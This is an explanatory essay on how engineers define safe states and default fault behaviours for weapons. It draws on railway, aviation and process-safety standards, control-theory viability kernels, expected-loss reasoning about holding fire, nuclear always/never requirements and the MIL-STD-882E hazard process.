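# Safe states for weapons when aborting, holding fire or returning may be dangerous

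## What a safe state is

A safe state is a condition of a system in which the risk it poses is acceptable for the phase of operation and the surroundings. Engineers usually choose this state early when designing a dangerous machine, then make the machine enter it when something breaks. For example, a lift's brakes grip and a reactor's control rods drop. This method suits weapons poorly. An air-defence battery that stops firing may let an attack through, an armed drone that flies home may be hit by its own side's missiles, and a missile that its crew aborts in flight must still land somewhere. Military programmes must still decide what a weapon will do when a part fails or a radio link drops, and much of the vocabulary for that decision comes from railways, factories and airliners.

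### The signal that falls to red

A wire holds the arm of an old semaphore signal at "clear". If the wire snaps, gravity brings the arm to "danger" and the next train stops. Signal engineers call this fail-safe, meaning that the equipment goes to a known safe state when something in it fails. The term was in daily use long before anyone defined it. The signal engineer Hadaway (1967) wrote in *Fail Safe* that he knew of no generally accepted definition, and he proposed defining it as a design quality that "under failure conditions will provide safety for traffic".

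Electric signalling applies the same idea through the track circuit, in which a current runs through the rails to a relay. A train's wheels divert the current, the relay drops, and the signalling system treats that stretch of line as occupied. A blown fuse, a broken rail or a stolen cable has the same effect. According to Network Rail's *Track circuits explained* (2019), a passenger guide from the company that runs most of Britain's tracks, a failed circuit normally acts as if a train were present. This delays trains, which wait at red while technicians look for the fault or move at reduced speed under manual signalling.

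All this works because of facts about trains rather than relays. A stationary train with red signals behind it endangers almost nobody. A moving train can reach that state because it has brakes and the signals give it enough room to stop, and it can stay there all night if necessary. If any one of these facts did not hold, a signal that falls to red would no longer obviously be a safety device.

Even on a railway, fail-safe design protects against some failures and not others. Hadaway drew a hypothetical circuit designed only to save power, with the relays normally switched off. A broken wire in it produced a false green, which made it useless, but a stray current from a neighbouring wire turned its signal red. In a conventional circuit, the same stray current can produce a false "clear". Signal engineers had chosen a layout that guards against the common faults (broken wires and lost power)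 and relied on insulation, careful installation and testing to prevent the rarer problem of stray currents. A driver also has to see a red signal and brake, so Hadaway considered the system fully fail-safe only with a trainstop, a lineside arm that trips the train's own brakes. He concluded that there is no absolute measure of how fail-safe a system is, and that the degree of safety depends on the engineer's judgement and the conditions of the particular railway.

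### Aircraft have no "off"

The railway logic mostly applies in factories too. A valve that needs power to stay open can have a spring that shuts it when the power fails, which stops the process. Aviation needed two further terms, which the rules for automatic landing in fog define well.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a fail-passive system as one whose failure causes no significant deviation in the aircraft's flight path or attitude. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) adds that the aircraft may be unable to continue the landing and the crew may need to do something else. Typically, the autopilot disconnects and leaves the aircraft flying straight and in trim. The definition used by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, adds that the pilot then takes control. Under the rule after *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General*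 in EASA's certification code, a fail-passive system may lose its automatic landing capability below the decision height (the height by which the pilot must have seen enough to land) no more than once in a thousand approaches. This design assumes there is a pilot in the cockpit. Without a pilot to take over, or a second system to do the pilot's job, nothing controls the aircraft after the autopilot disconnects.

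A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a failure, usually through redundancy. Under the FAA's definition, the aircraft can complete the approach and touchdown after any single component fails, using the components that still work. One acceptable layout has three autopilots, so if one fails, the other two can still check each other.

The expense is necessary because an aircraft cannot stop in flight. Shutting everything down at 10,000 feet does not put it in a safe state. The nearest equivalent to the railway's red signal is being parked on the ground, and the aircraft can get there only by completing the landing. The FAA's rules use an "alert height", which the airline proposes and the FAA approves, at or below 200 feet above the runway and typically no lower than 50. If a redundant part of the flight controls fails above that height, the crew must break off the approach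 and climb away. If the same part fails below it, the aircraft must be capable of finishing the landing. The correct response to the same fault therefore depends on the aircraft's height, and can change within a few seconds of descent.

Climbing away only prolongs the flight, using fuel and leading to another approach at the same airport or a different one. The FAA therefore wants a safe climb-out to remain possible from any height down to touchdown, after any failure that the manufacturer has not shown to be extremely improbable. After a failure in a fail-passive system, the crew must normally abandon the approach, but the FAA lets the pilot continue if that seems safer. An airliner in flight has conditions that are each acceptable for a limited time, and the crew needs skill to move between them.

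### Civil definitions

The general standards for functional safety are loose enough to cover both trains and aircraft, though they fit trains better. IEC 61508 is the parent standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511-1 is its counterpart for process plants such as refineries. The glossary published by the equipment maker Schneider Electric gives the IEC 61511-1 definition of a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved". This is nearly circular, so the designer has to work out what safety means for a particular plant. In most plants it means a shutdown.

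A related definition in IEC 61508-4 shows the assumption behind that answer. The standard counts a failure as "safe" if it triggers the safety function needlessly or makes a needless trigger more likely. By this definition, a refinery that shuts down for no reason has failed safely. That makes sense where a false alarm costs money and a missed alarm kills people. It doesn't suit an air-defence battery under attack, because people can also die if the battery stops firing without cause.

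ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, uses the idea of unreasonable risk. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chipmaker Microchip, uses the same wording and defines a safe state as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk". The system need not be off. A car that keeps driving at low speed after a fault could be in a safe state, while a car that shuts off its engine in the fast lane might not be.

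J3016, SAE International's standard vocabulary for driving automation, uses "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition to which a person or the automation brings the vehicle when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull off the road or stop in its own lane. "Minimal risk" is more accurate than "safe" because the least risky condition available may still be dangerous, as when a vehicle stops in a live motorway lane.

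Military engineers borrow from these standards. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, describe how a programme could use the car standard's analyses to support work under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. They consider only electrical and electronic systems, because the military standard covers a wider range of hazards, and they find that the two standards' risk levels don't directly correspond. A programme can therefore use the car standard's methods of analysis, but it still has to judge for itself which risks are acceptable.

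### Two definitions in one guide

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) contains two conflicting definitions of a safe state. The guide is not binding, and it covers all uncrewed military systems, whether on land, at sea or in the air.

Under section 2.2, a system is in a safe state when the risk from it is acceptable "for the operational mode and environment". The Department uses "state" to mean a condition of the machine as its designers see it, such as "weapons armed", and "mode" to mean what the machine is being used for, such as transit, maintenance or an engagement. The same state can be safe in one mode and unsafe in another. In the Department's example, "weapons armed" is not a safe state during logistics or before deployment, but it is safe ("except to the enemy") when engaging a target.

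The glossary defines a safe state in absolute terms, as one in which a platform or system "can perform no harm to humans, or other entities". The definition doesn't mention mode or environment, and it has no exception for the enemy.

An armed launcher with a missile ready and a confirmed hostile aircraft in front of it can be in a safe state under section 2.2, but not under the glossary. Under section 2.2, the crew asks how likely the launcher is to cause a mishap, which the Department defines as an event or series of events that results in *unintentional* death, injury, damage or loss. Shooting down the hostile aircraft is intentional, so it does not count. If the launcher is unlikely to fire early, hit a friendly aircraft or explode on its rails, being armed may well be acceptable, and the launcher is then in a safe state. Under the glossary, the crew asks only whether the launcher can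 do harm. It can, however reliable it is, because it is designed to do harm. The crew can therefore satisfy the glossary only by disarming the launcher, which takes it out of the fight.

The exception for the enemy is narrow, because risks to civilians and friendly forces still count. The Department lists firing on unintended targets among its example mishaps. It is harder to classify harm to bystanders that a commander foresees and accepts but does not want. Whether such harm is "unintentional" is a question about intentions that engineers cannot settle by analysing the launcher.

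The glossary's definition has the advantage that an inspector can check whether a weapon is disarmed without knowing anything about the battle. In a depot, a ship's magazine or a workshop, that is the right thing to check. Section 2.2 is harder to apply because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and to whom, and the operator or the machine has to determine what the circumstances are. Whether a weapon is engaging a target, unlike whether it is armed, depends partly on facts about the world outside it, and sensors and people get such facts wrong. The Department also advises operators to consider an uncrewed system unsafe until they can verify a safe state. If safety depends on the surroundings, a complete verification has to cover them as well as the weapon's switches.

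Still, only the relative definition is useful for a weapon in combat, because the absolute one rules out every condition in which the weapon can do its job. The Department defines "fail safe" as reverting to a predicted or known safe state, and its design precepts call for an abort function that takes the system to one. Two contractors could both claim to have followed the guide and still build weapons that respond differently to the same fault. One who reads "safe" as the glossary defines it will build a weapon that disarms itself on every serious fault, while one who relies on section 2.2 may build a weapon that keeps firing after such a fault during an engagement.

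### Abort, hold fire, return to base

People tend to say that a weapon should abort, hold fire or return if something goes wrong. Each of these can be a default behaviour, meaning what a system does without a new order when a stated trigger occurs, such as a fault or a lost link. Each is also an action, which can end in a safe or an unsafe state.

To abort is to end an operation that is under way. The word covers both a pilot deciding not to release a bomb and a crew calling off a missile already in the air. These situations are very different because the missile still has to go somewhere. The Department of Defense wants operators to be able to abort an uncrewed system's mission "if appropriate and feasible", which implies that aborting will sometimes be inappropriate or infeasible. It also treats an accidental abort as a danger, and gives the example of a kill or abort switch that needs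 two independent actions in a fixed order. The emergency stop on a factory machine usually takes a single push, because a needless stop there does little harm.

Hold fire is an emergency order to stop firing and, where possible, to stop missiles already in flight. Of the three, it looks most like the railway signal because it calls a halt, but it doesn't stop the enemy the way a red signal stops the other trains.

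Return to base means that a vehicle travels back to a place where its operators can recover it, as many civilian drones do when they lose their radio connection. The Department lists "unsafe UxS returns to base" (UxS is its abbreviation for unmanned systems) among its safety concerns. A returning vehicle may be damaged or still have live weapons on board, which could endanger the people on its own side who are waiting for it. The Department wants operators to be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission.

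## Why no single state is safe in combat

Aborting, holding fire and returning to base each work in some circumstances and get people killed in others. Designers would prefer a universal safe state, one that suits every fault at every moment of a mission. Such a state must be harmless, so that the risk is acceptable once the machine is in it; reachable from every condition the machine might be in when the fault occurs; and stable, so that the machine can stay there until somebody deals with it.

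Some machines have a single safe state. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI products, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which can be made safe by switching it off. A weapon in combat has no such state, for four reasons.

### Harmless, reachable and stable

When there is an enemy, no single state meets the requirement of being harmless. A battery that holds fire no longer endangers friendly aircraft, but it leaves the people it was defending exposed to whatever it would have shot down. Unlike the danger from a moving train, much of the danger in combat comes from the other side and continues when one's own machine stops. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that everyone involved in running nuclear power stations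 and spacecraft wants them to work safely, whereas military systems exist because of adversaries.

An enemy can also learn a weapon's default behaviour and try to trigger it, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". If a battery goes silent whenever its identification equipment fails, the enemy has a good reason to make that equipment fail. By contrast, only a saboteur would gain in this way from tripping a refinery's shutdown.

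A weapon with a live warhead is not in a stable safe state, even when it has stopped moving. The explosives on a drone that has landed in a field with its motor off still threaten whoever finds it. A missile in flight cannot stop and hold its position.

Friendly defences can stop a drone from reaching a safe state. A drone is safe when parked at its base with its weapons removed, but to get there it may have to fly over its own side's air-defence batteries. These could shoot it down, especially if the radio that identifies it as friendly isn't working.

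Short decision times can also make a safe state unreachable, as when it takes two minutes to reach and the crew has twenty seconds. The crew of an airliner above its alert height can climb away and reconsider, but a ship's crew watching a low-flying missile approach may not have time to find out what has gone wrong.

Weapons do have safe states in some situations. A crated missile in a depot meets all the requirements, and a drone with plenty of fuel can acceptably circle over its own territory for an hour or two. But no single state is acceptable for the whole mission, so a designer cannot pick one in advance and send the weapon there after every fault.

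### A safe set that may be empty

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, has a more general version of the argument. Engineers describe a machine by its state $x$, a list of numbers such as position, speed and remaining fuel, and define a set $L$ of acceptable states. They then look for the states from which the machine can *remain* in $L$ whatever disturbances occur. If "acceptable" means not having crashed, a car one metre from a wall at 100 km/h is still in $L$, but it cannot stop in time to remain there.

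A set that a controller can keep the machine inside is called an invariant set, and the largest one within the acceptable states is the viability kernel. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, define the kernel over a given period, which in simplified notation is

$$S = \{\, x \in L \;:\; \forall d \;\; \exists u \;\; \forall s, \;\; x(s) \in L \,\}$$

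A starting state $x$ belongs to $S$ if, for every strategy $d$ the disturbance might follow, there is some control $u$ that keeps the machine's state $x(s)$ acceptable at every time $s$. The disturbance could be wind, but Choi and colleagues also let it react to what the controller does, without foreseeing the controller's later moves. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) treats the problem as a game between two players, one trying to drive the machine out of the acceptable set and the other trying to keep it in.

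Choi and colleagues note that if $S$ is empty, safety "can never be guaranteed" against the worst disturbance. Suppose a battery holds six interceptors, each certain to destroy one missile, and $L$ is the condition that no missile has got through. Against an enemy with four missiles, the fully loaded battery is in $S$. Against an enemy who can fire seven at once, the same battery is outside $S$ even when fully loaded, so $S$ is empty.

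The engineer can sometimes make the set non-empty again by accepting more risk. If $L$ allows one missile to get through, the full battery is back in $S$ even against seven. The engineer must decide how much risk is acceptable, because the mathematics does not determine it. Requiring safety for a shorter period also helps. Choi and colleagues observe that the kernel for a limited time is generally larger than the one for all time, because a machine can often stay safe for a while but not indefinitely. The drone circling with fuel in its tanks is an example.

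Nobody can calculate $S$ for a real battle. The usual numerical methods become impractical as the number of variables grows, and *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that existing methods for computing viability kernels can classify unsafe states as safe. The calculation also needs a limit on the disturbance. Weather records give a reasonable limit for gusts, but an enemy has reason to exceed whatever limit the designer assumed.

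The formula assumes that the controller knows the machine's state, which favors the defender. In practice, a battery's crew may not know whether the object on its radar is a bomber or an airliner. If the crew knew, it could fire at a bomber and spare an airliner, and both situations might count as safe. Without that knowledge, the crew has to decide using probabilities.

### When firing has the lower expected loss

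Suppose a battery's radar shows a track (an object it is following) just as the identification equipment fails. Let $q$ be the probability that the track is hostile, $H$ the loss if it is hostile and the battery does not engage it, and $F$ the loss if the battery hits a friend or a civilian.

Holding fire leads to a loss of $H$ with probability $q$, so its expected loss is $qH$. Firing leads to a loss of $F$ with probability $1-q$, so its expected loss is $(1-q)F$. Firing therefore has the lower expected loss when $q$ exceeds $F/(F+H)$. This assumes that the interceptor always hits, but the threshold is the same for a less accurate interceptor that is equally likely to hit friend and enemy.

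The numbers below are purely illustrative. In both rows a hostile track that gets through kills 10 people ($H = 10$).

| If the track is not hostile, it is | $F$ | Fire if $q$ exceeds | Expected deaths from firing at $q = 0.5$ | Expected deaths from holding at $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a friendly jet with a crew of two | 2 | 0.17 | 1 | 5 |
| an airliner with 290 people aboard | 290 | 0.97 | 145 | 5 |

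Both rows have the same fault and the same probability that the track is hostile, yet the battery should fire in one case and hold fire in the other. The designer of the identification equipment cannot determine the right default by working on the equipment alone, because the choice depends on who else is flying nearby.

Usually the crew won't know what the track is if it isn't hostile. If one in ten of the harmless possibilities is the airliner and the rest are jets, the average $F$ is about 31 and the threshold rises to about 0.75. Even if only one in a hundred is the airliner, the threshold is 0.33, roughly double the jet's. A battery near a civil air route should therefore require much more certainty before firing than one in airspace cleared of civilian traffic, assuming it really is clear.

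$H$ also varies. If a second battery behind the first would stop four out of five attackers, the expected loss when the first battery holds fire falls from 10 lives to 2, and the threshold for the jet rises from 0.17 to 0.5. This resembles the fail-passive autopilot, which can safely disengage when there is a pilot to take over.

The rule leaves out the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians and requires attackers to take feasible care over what they are attacking. A crew cannot defend a shot merely by showing that $q$ had passed 0.17. The rule also gives equal weight to a soldier's life and a civilian's, and none to the enemy's.

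No instrument displays $q$, so the crew has to estimate it, often from the sensors whose failure made the estimate necessary. An error does harm only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold, but then it can be fatal. A crew that trusts its equipment too much may not notice such an error, as in one of the two cases in which US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

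$F$ also leaves out escalation, since it counts the people in the aircraft but not anyone who dies in a war that follows. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats a warning by Meserole, made in a discussion of AI and nuclear command, that if another country mistook a military AI accident for aggression, the situation would be exceedingly hard to de-escalate. In a crisis between nuclear powers, that possibility could easily outweigh everything in the table. But the risk of escalation doesn't always favour holding fire, because an attack that gets through can also start a war.

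### Always and never

Those responsible for nuclear weapons have faced this conflict for decades. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. In *On the Precipice*, a study of nuclear command systems for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) describes these two requirements in the usual terms of positive control, which ensures that the weapons can always be used as ordered, and negative control, which ensures that nobody can use them without the President's explicit authorisation.

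In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan writes that US commands "have been asked to do the impossible". They had to be ready to strike at any hour, even after absorbing a nuclear attack, and never have a serious accident. Sagan calls this the "always/never dilemma", a phrase he credits to Peter Feaver. He judged that the commands had done worse than people knew at the time and better than anyone should have expected. The blogger Milan reproduces the passage in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

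The published requirements for the warhead itself strongly favour "never" over "always". Before the warhead receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In an accident such as an aircraft crash, the limit is one in a million. On the "always" side, the assessment requirement for reliability is often 0.9 or above, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*. These figures measure different things, so their ratio would mean little, but a requirement that may allow nearly one dud in ten is a very different standard from a one-in-a-billion limit on accidental detonation. Commanders can compensate for duds by having more weapons, but they have no way to compensate for an accidental nuclear explosion.

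A nuclear warhead comes close to having a universal safe state, which is being permanently disabled. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes an approach for Sandia National Laboratories in which a severe enough accident must leave the warhead permanently unable to produce a nuclear explosion before the protection around its critical parts fails. The warhead can reach this state without human action and stays in it because the damage is irreversible. However, this state protects only against nuclear detonation. Donnell counts 32 accidents in which a weapon's explosive detonated or burned or radioactive material escaped. None produced even a partial nuclear detonation, but the bomber crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968 left significant contamination.

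Sandia's early designers assumed, without much technical basis, that damage such as a short circuit would turn a weapon into a dud. Later work found that some short circuits made the weapon more dangerous. A bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft, as two did over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, also goes through much the same physical conditions as one dropped deliberately. The designers responded by requiring a distinct signal of human intent.

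This solution works only if losing the individual weapon is acceptable. Permanently disabling an air-defence battery while missiles are coming towards it isn't safe unless something else can take its place.

Command systems have no single safe state either. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that an American attack would consist of only five, and he knew the system was new. He did not report an attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says the system had misread sunlight passing through cloud. In terms of the rule, Petrov thought $q$ was low, while the loss from responding to a false alarm was enormous.

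The rule fits his case only loosely, because a retaliatory strike would not have saved the people targeted by the first five missiles. The main purpose of "always" is to deter an enemy by convincing it that the defender would retaliate. The expected-loss rule leaves out this effect because it treats the probability of attack as fixed, but an enemy may study the defender's defaults before deciding whether to attack.

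Specialists disagree about why false alarms have not ended in disaster. A safety engineer writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) mostly credits the very conservative engineering of nuclear command systems. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits good judgment and luck, citing false warnings caused by a training tape and a 46-cent computer chip. The article also warns that training crews to expect a surprise attack could bias them towards "always" and make an unnecessary nuclear war more likely. The absence of a disaster fits both explanations, so it can't show that a system biased towards "always" would be safe.

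### Should not firing be the default?

Many people would say that a weapon should not fire when in doubt. Scharre's work supplies the best case for this, although he was comparing autonomous weapons with weapons that need a person's approval for each engagement, not proposing a rule for every fault. A weapon that needs approval does nothing without it, so if it starts to pick the wrong targets, the operator can refuse the next shot. An autonomous weapon with the same flaw may keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

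Scharre measures the danger by the damage a weapon could do before a person corrects it. He imagines the same faulty targeting software in several anti-radar weapons. In a homing missile that flies for about four and a half minutes, the fault can cause one bad strike within a small area. In a loitering munition that searches for over two and a half hours, it can also cause one bad strike, but anywhere within a much larger area. An autonomous drone with several missiles could make a series of bad strikes. Identical drones would probably share the flaw, so many of them could fail together. People also make terrible mistakes, but thousands of soldiers are unlikely to make the same one at the same time.

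The expected-loss rule can account for this by counting every wrong shot that a flaw causes before someone stops it. If one flaw leads to ten friendly jets being hit, $F$ becomes 20 and the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.67. But a flaw that wrongly stops weapons from firing can also spread through a fleet. If ten attacks get through because of it, $H$ also grows tenfold and the threshold returns to 0.17. The fleet argument is therefore a reason to hold fire only where wrong shots would multiply faster than missed attacks, or be harder to stop. That is plausible in peacetime, when friendly and civilian aircraft vastly outnumber attackers, but less so during a large raid, particularly if the enemy caused the fault.

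Both firing and holding fire can do irreversible harm, since an interceptor may hit an airliner and a missile that isn't intercepted may hit a barracks. But a crew holding fire can often change its mind a few seconds later, perhaps with a better idea of what the track is. This is a good reason to wait until the last moment at which an interceptor could still reach the target, after which the decision to hold fire can't be reversed either.

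There is also a serious case against making inaction the default. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, argues that a defence system should often keep working in a degraded condition because "inaction can itself be a mission failure". In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017), Brian Hall, an autonomy analyst on the US Joint Staff, wrote that troops won't use a weapon unless they believe it will do what it should when it should. He also noted that the United States has for decades had defensive systems that use lethal force autonomously, including the Phalanx gun, which protects ships against missiles. If such a gun held fire by default in the last seconds before impact, the ship would be hit.

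Safeguards against wrong shots also block some legitimate ones. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) tabulates what happens when either a human operator or a machine can veto an attack on something they perceive as protected, such as a hospital. A protected object is hit only if both are wrong, but a legitimate target escapes if either is. If each were independently wrong 10% of the time, protected objects would be hit 1% of the time and legitimate targets would escape 19% of the time. The table records those escapes as a military objective not achieved, which could mean deaths if the objective was to stop a missile.

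The deaths from inaction therefore belong in the calculation, but including them doesn't make firing the right default. Suppose that a hostile track would kill 200 people on a ship and that a friendly jet carries two. The threshold for firing is then just under 0.01. Over a thousand tracks, of which ten are hostile, a crew that fired at everything would kill 1,980 people on its own side to save 2,000. The rule narrowly favours firing, but no navy could fight that way, because pilots would stop flying anywhere near the fleet. A small overestimate of $q$ would also turn the supposed gain into a loss.

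Whether a weapon should keep firing after a fault depends on the weapon and where it is used. For a strike drone looking for a radar, failing to attack often means only a lost opportunity, so $H$ is low and not firing is usually the better default. Not firing is also usually better for almost any weapon near busy civilian airspace. The case for continuing to fire is much stronger for a last-ditch defence against incoming missiles in an area with little friendly traffic. Somebody has to decide beforehand which situation the weapon will be in and recognise when it has changed.

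The Aegis combat system controls the air defences of many US Navy ships. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) describes how, before each deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour that the captain can activate. A package that suits the open ocean in wartime could be disastrous in a strait with many airliners overhead, so safety depends partly on which package the captain chooses.

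## How system safety standards treat the problem

Engineers and officials approve the available packages of automatic behaviour long before a captain picks one for a deployment. For US weapons, they usually do this under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). It can apply to any system the Department buys, from design to disposal, and binds a contractor when the contract calls for it.

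The standard has eight steps. A programme writes down how it will do the safety work, identifies the hazards, rates their risks, lists possible remedies, adopts some of them, checks that they work, gets an official to accept the remaining risk, and monitors the risks while the weapon is in service. Each hazard has an entry in a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can see.

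### One hazard from start to finish

The US Department of Defense's 2021 guide to uncrewed systems illustrates the hazard "weapon releases after the link is lost" with a drone that is set to return to base if it loses its link. The drone's weapons are energised, and the link drops just after the operator commands it to fire. The drone now has two conflicting instructions, and nobody can tell it which to follow or cancel the shot if friendly soldiers walk into the target area.

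The engineers have to define the hazard as a release that the operator no longer wants, because a release without a link isn't always a fault. The 2021 guide allows software to consent to a release under criteria that the operator set or verified beforehand. The hazard's cause is a link that fails after the command but before the release, and the possible mishap is the death of people the operator did not mean to hit.

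Next comes the rating. The Department of Defense uses four severity categories. A Catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A Critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps involve lost working days or at least $100,000, and Negligible ones involve less than that. The engineers combine the severity with a probability to get a risk level:

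| Probability over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (likely to occur often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (likely at some time) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (unlikely but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (generally under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

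A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that can no longer occur.

An unwanted release could kill someone, so its severity is Catastrophic. If the engineers judge that it will probably happen at some time in the drone's life, its probability is Occasional and the risk is High.

The highest category on the severity scale starts at a single death, so shooting down a friendly two-seat jet and shooting down an airliner fall into the same category, although the expected-loss rule gave them very different firing thresholds. The crash of a $10 million drone that hurts no one also falls into it. A military service can approve a tailored scale, but a programme using the standard scale cannot tell from the matrix which of these mishaps it should work hardest to prevent.

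The probability is also hard to estimate. The Department generally prefers measured frequencies to verbal judgements, but how often links fail on a training range is a poor guide to how often they will fail in a war in which the enemy is jamming them. Fleet size also matters, because a mishap rated Remote is unlikely in a single drone's lifetime but can reasonably be expected across the whole fleet.

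The engineers then look for remedies, which the Department ranks from most to least effective. The best is to eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design, such as a drone that physically cannot release a weapon without a live signal from its operator. If that isn't feasible, they can alter the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, perhaps by making a fire command expire after a short time. The third option is to add engineered features that interrupt the sequence of events leading to the mishap, such as an independent device that disables weapon release when the link has been down too long.

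Warning devices rank fourth. An alarm at the control station would alert the operator that the link had failed, but the operator could no longer command the drone and could at best warn nearby troops. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment rank last, and for this drone might include a rule to energise the weapons as late as possible. The Department wants programmes to avoid relying on these measures alone against Catastrophic or Critical mishaps, and neither training nor warnings can get a hazard classed as Eliminated.

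This ranking makes sense for accidents, but the top-ranked remedy, a weapon that needs a live signal, is also the easiest for an enemy to defeat by jamming. The Department asks programmes to reduce risk "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance", so a programme may reject that remedy because it would make the drone useless under jamming. It might choose the expiring command and the independent device instead. If analysis and tests then support a rating of Improbable, the risk falls from High to Medium, the lowest level possible for a Catastrophic hazard until somebody eliminates it.

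Before the drone exposes anyone to this risk, an authority named in the Department's acquisition instructions must accept it. The Department defines acceptable risk as risk that this authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so whether a weapon is in a safe state depends partly on the authority's decision. For High and Serious risks, a representative of the command that will use the weapon must formally agree before the authority accepts them. The programme may need separate acceptances for tests and operational use, and another if the risk turns out to be higher or lower than expected.

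### When nobody can intervene

Software needs a different rating because engineers cannot estimate its chance of failure from past breakdowns, as they can for a motor or a valve. The Department of Defense assigns software a criticality index based on the severity of the possible mishap and the amount of control the software has. The index determines the level of rigor, which is how thoroughly the programme must check the software.

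| Software control category | Role of the software | Index for a Catastrophic mishap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of a planned intervention to prevent the mishap | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or other software must complete, with redundant safeguards | 2 |
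| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor provides safety information | 5 |

Index 1 requires the programme to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and to conduct in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 drops the analysis of the design as well. Index 4, which applies to less severe mishaps, requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing.

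Whether a system is "autonomous" in this sense does not depend on its intelligence. A simple timer that releases a bomb when nobody can stop it is in category 1, while a sophisticated image classifier may be in category 3 if a person decides whether to fire and independent checks can catch the classifier's mistakes.

A lost link can change the category of software that hasn't itself changed. While the link works, a drone's weapon-release software might be in category 3, because the operator has to complete each command and other safeguards are in place. After the link drops, the same software may hold a fire command that nobody can cancel, which puts it in category 1. A programme that considered only normal operation would give the software index 2 and could skip analysing the code that decides what happens to the pending command.

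Adding an independent device to stop the release might move the software to category 2, but the index for a Catastrophic mishap would still be 1. The device makes the mishap less likely, but the software still needs as much checking.

The programme can still leave the index 1 tasks unfinished, but it must then record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The programme manager decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask the responsible authority to accept a High risk. An official can therefore accept a weapon whose release code nobody has fully analysed, as long as the record shows this.

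### Losses that never become mishaps

If the programme makes the drone hold fire by default whenever it loses its link, the risk of an unwanted weapon release falls sharply. But if the enemy jams the link while the drone is protecting a patrol, attackers could overrun the patrol while the drone circles above without firing.

The hazard-tracking system may contain no entry for these deaths. Under the standard, a mishap has to be unintentional, and here the enemy killed the patrol on purpose and the drone did what its designers intended. The definition doesn't mention enemy action, so an engineer could argue that the deaths were unintentional from the patrol's point of view. But most of the process concerns harm that the system might cause by accident, so it is hard to apply to a default that works as designed and lets an attack through.

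The loss instead counts against operational effectiveness. If the specification requires the drone to support troops under jamming, holding fire fails to meet a performance requirement. Operational testers, who judge how well a weapon works in realistic conditions, might record it as a failed mission. The Department of Defense defines system safety as the pursuit of acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost". Effectiveness therefore limits what safety engineers can do, but they don't include deaths that result from lost effectiveness in their matrix.

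The user's representative is the person most likely to notice that the drone won't protect the patrol. They take part throughout the safety process, but the programme needs their formal agreement only for Serious and High risks. If holding fire lowers the mishap risk to Medium, the programme no longer needs that agreement, even though the patrol loses the drone's protection.

There are good reasons to keep the definition narrow. If every death in battle counted as a mishap, safety engineers would have to judge tactics and enemy intentions, and hardly any weapon would have a risk rating below High. A programme could also excuse a weapon's tendency to hit friendly troops by pointing to the enemies it kills, which is harder to do when safety is reviewed separately.

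The boundary isn't completely rigid either. The US Department of Defense lists "performance degradation" among its example mishaps for uncrewed systems. Under its 2021 guide, programmes should also put the safety of personnel first when uncrewed and crewed systems work together, for example by having a machine defend people under hostile fire even at the risk of being destroyed. A programme that took this example seriously could count an undefended patrol as a safety failure, though the parent standard gives little help in doing so.

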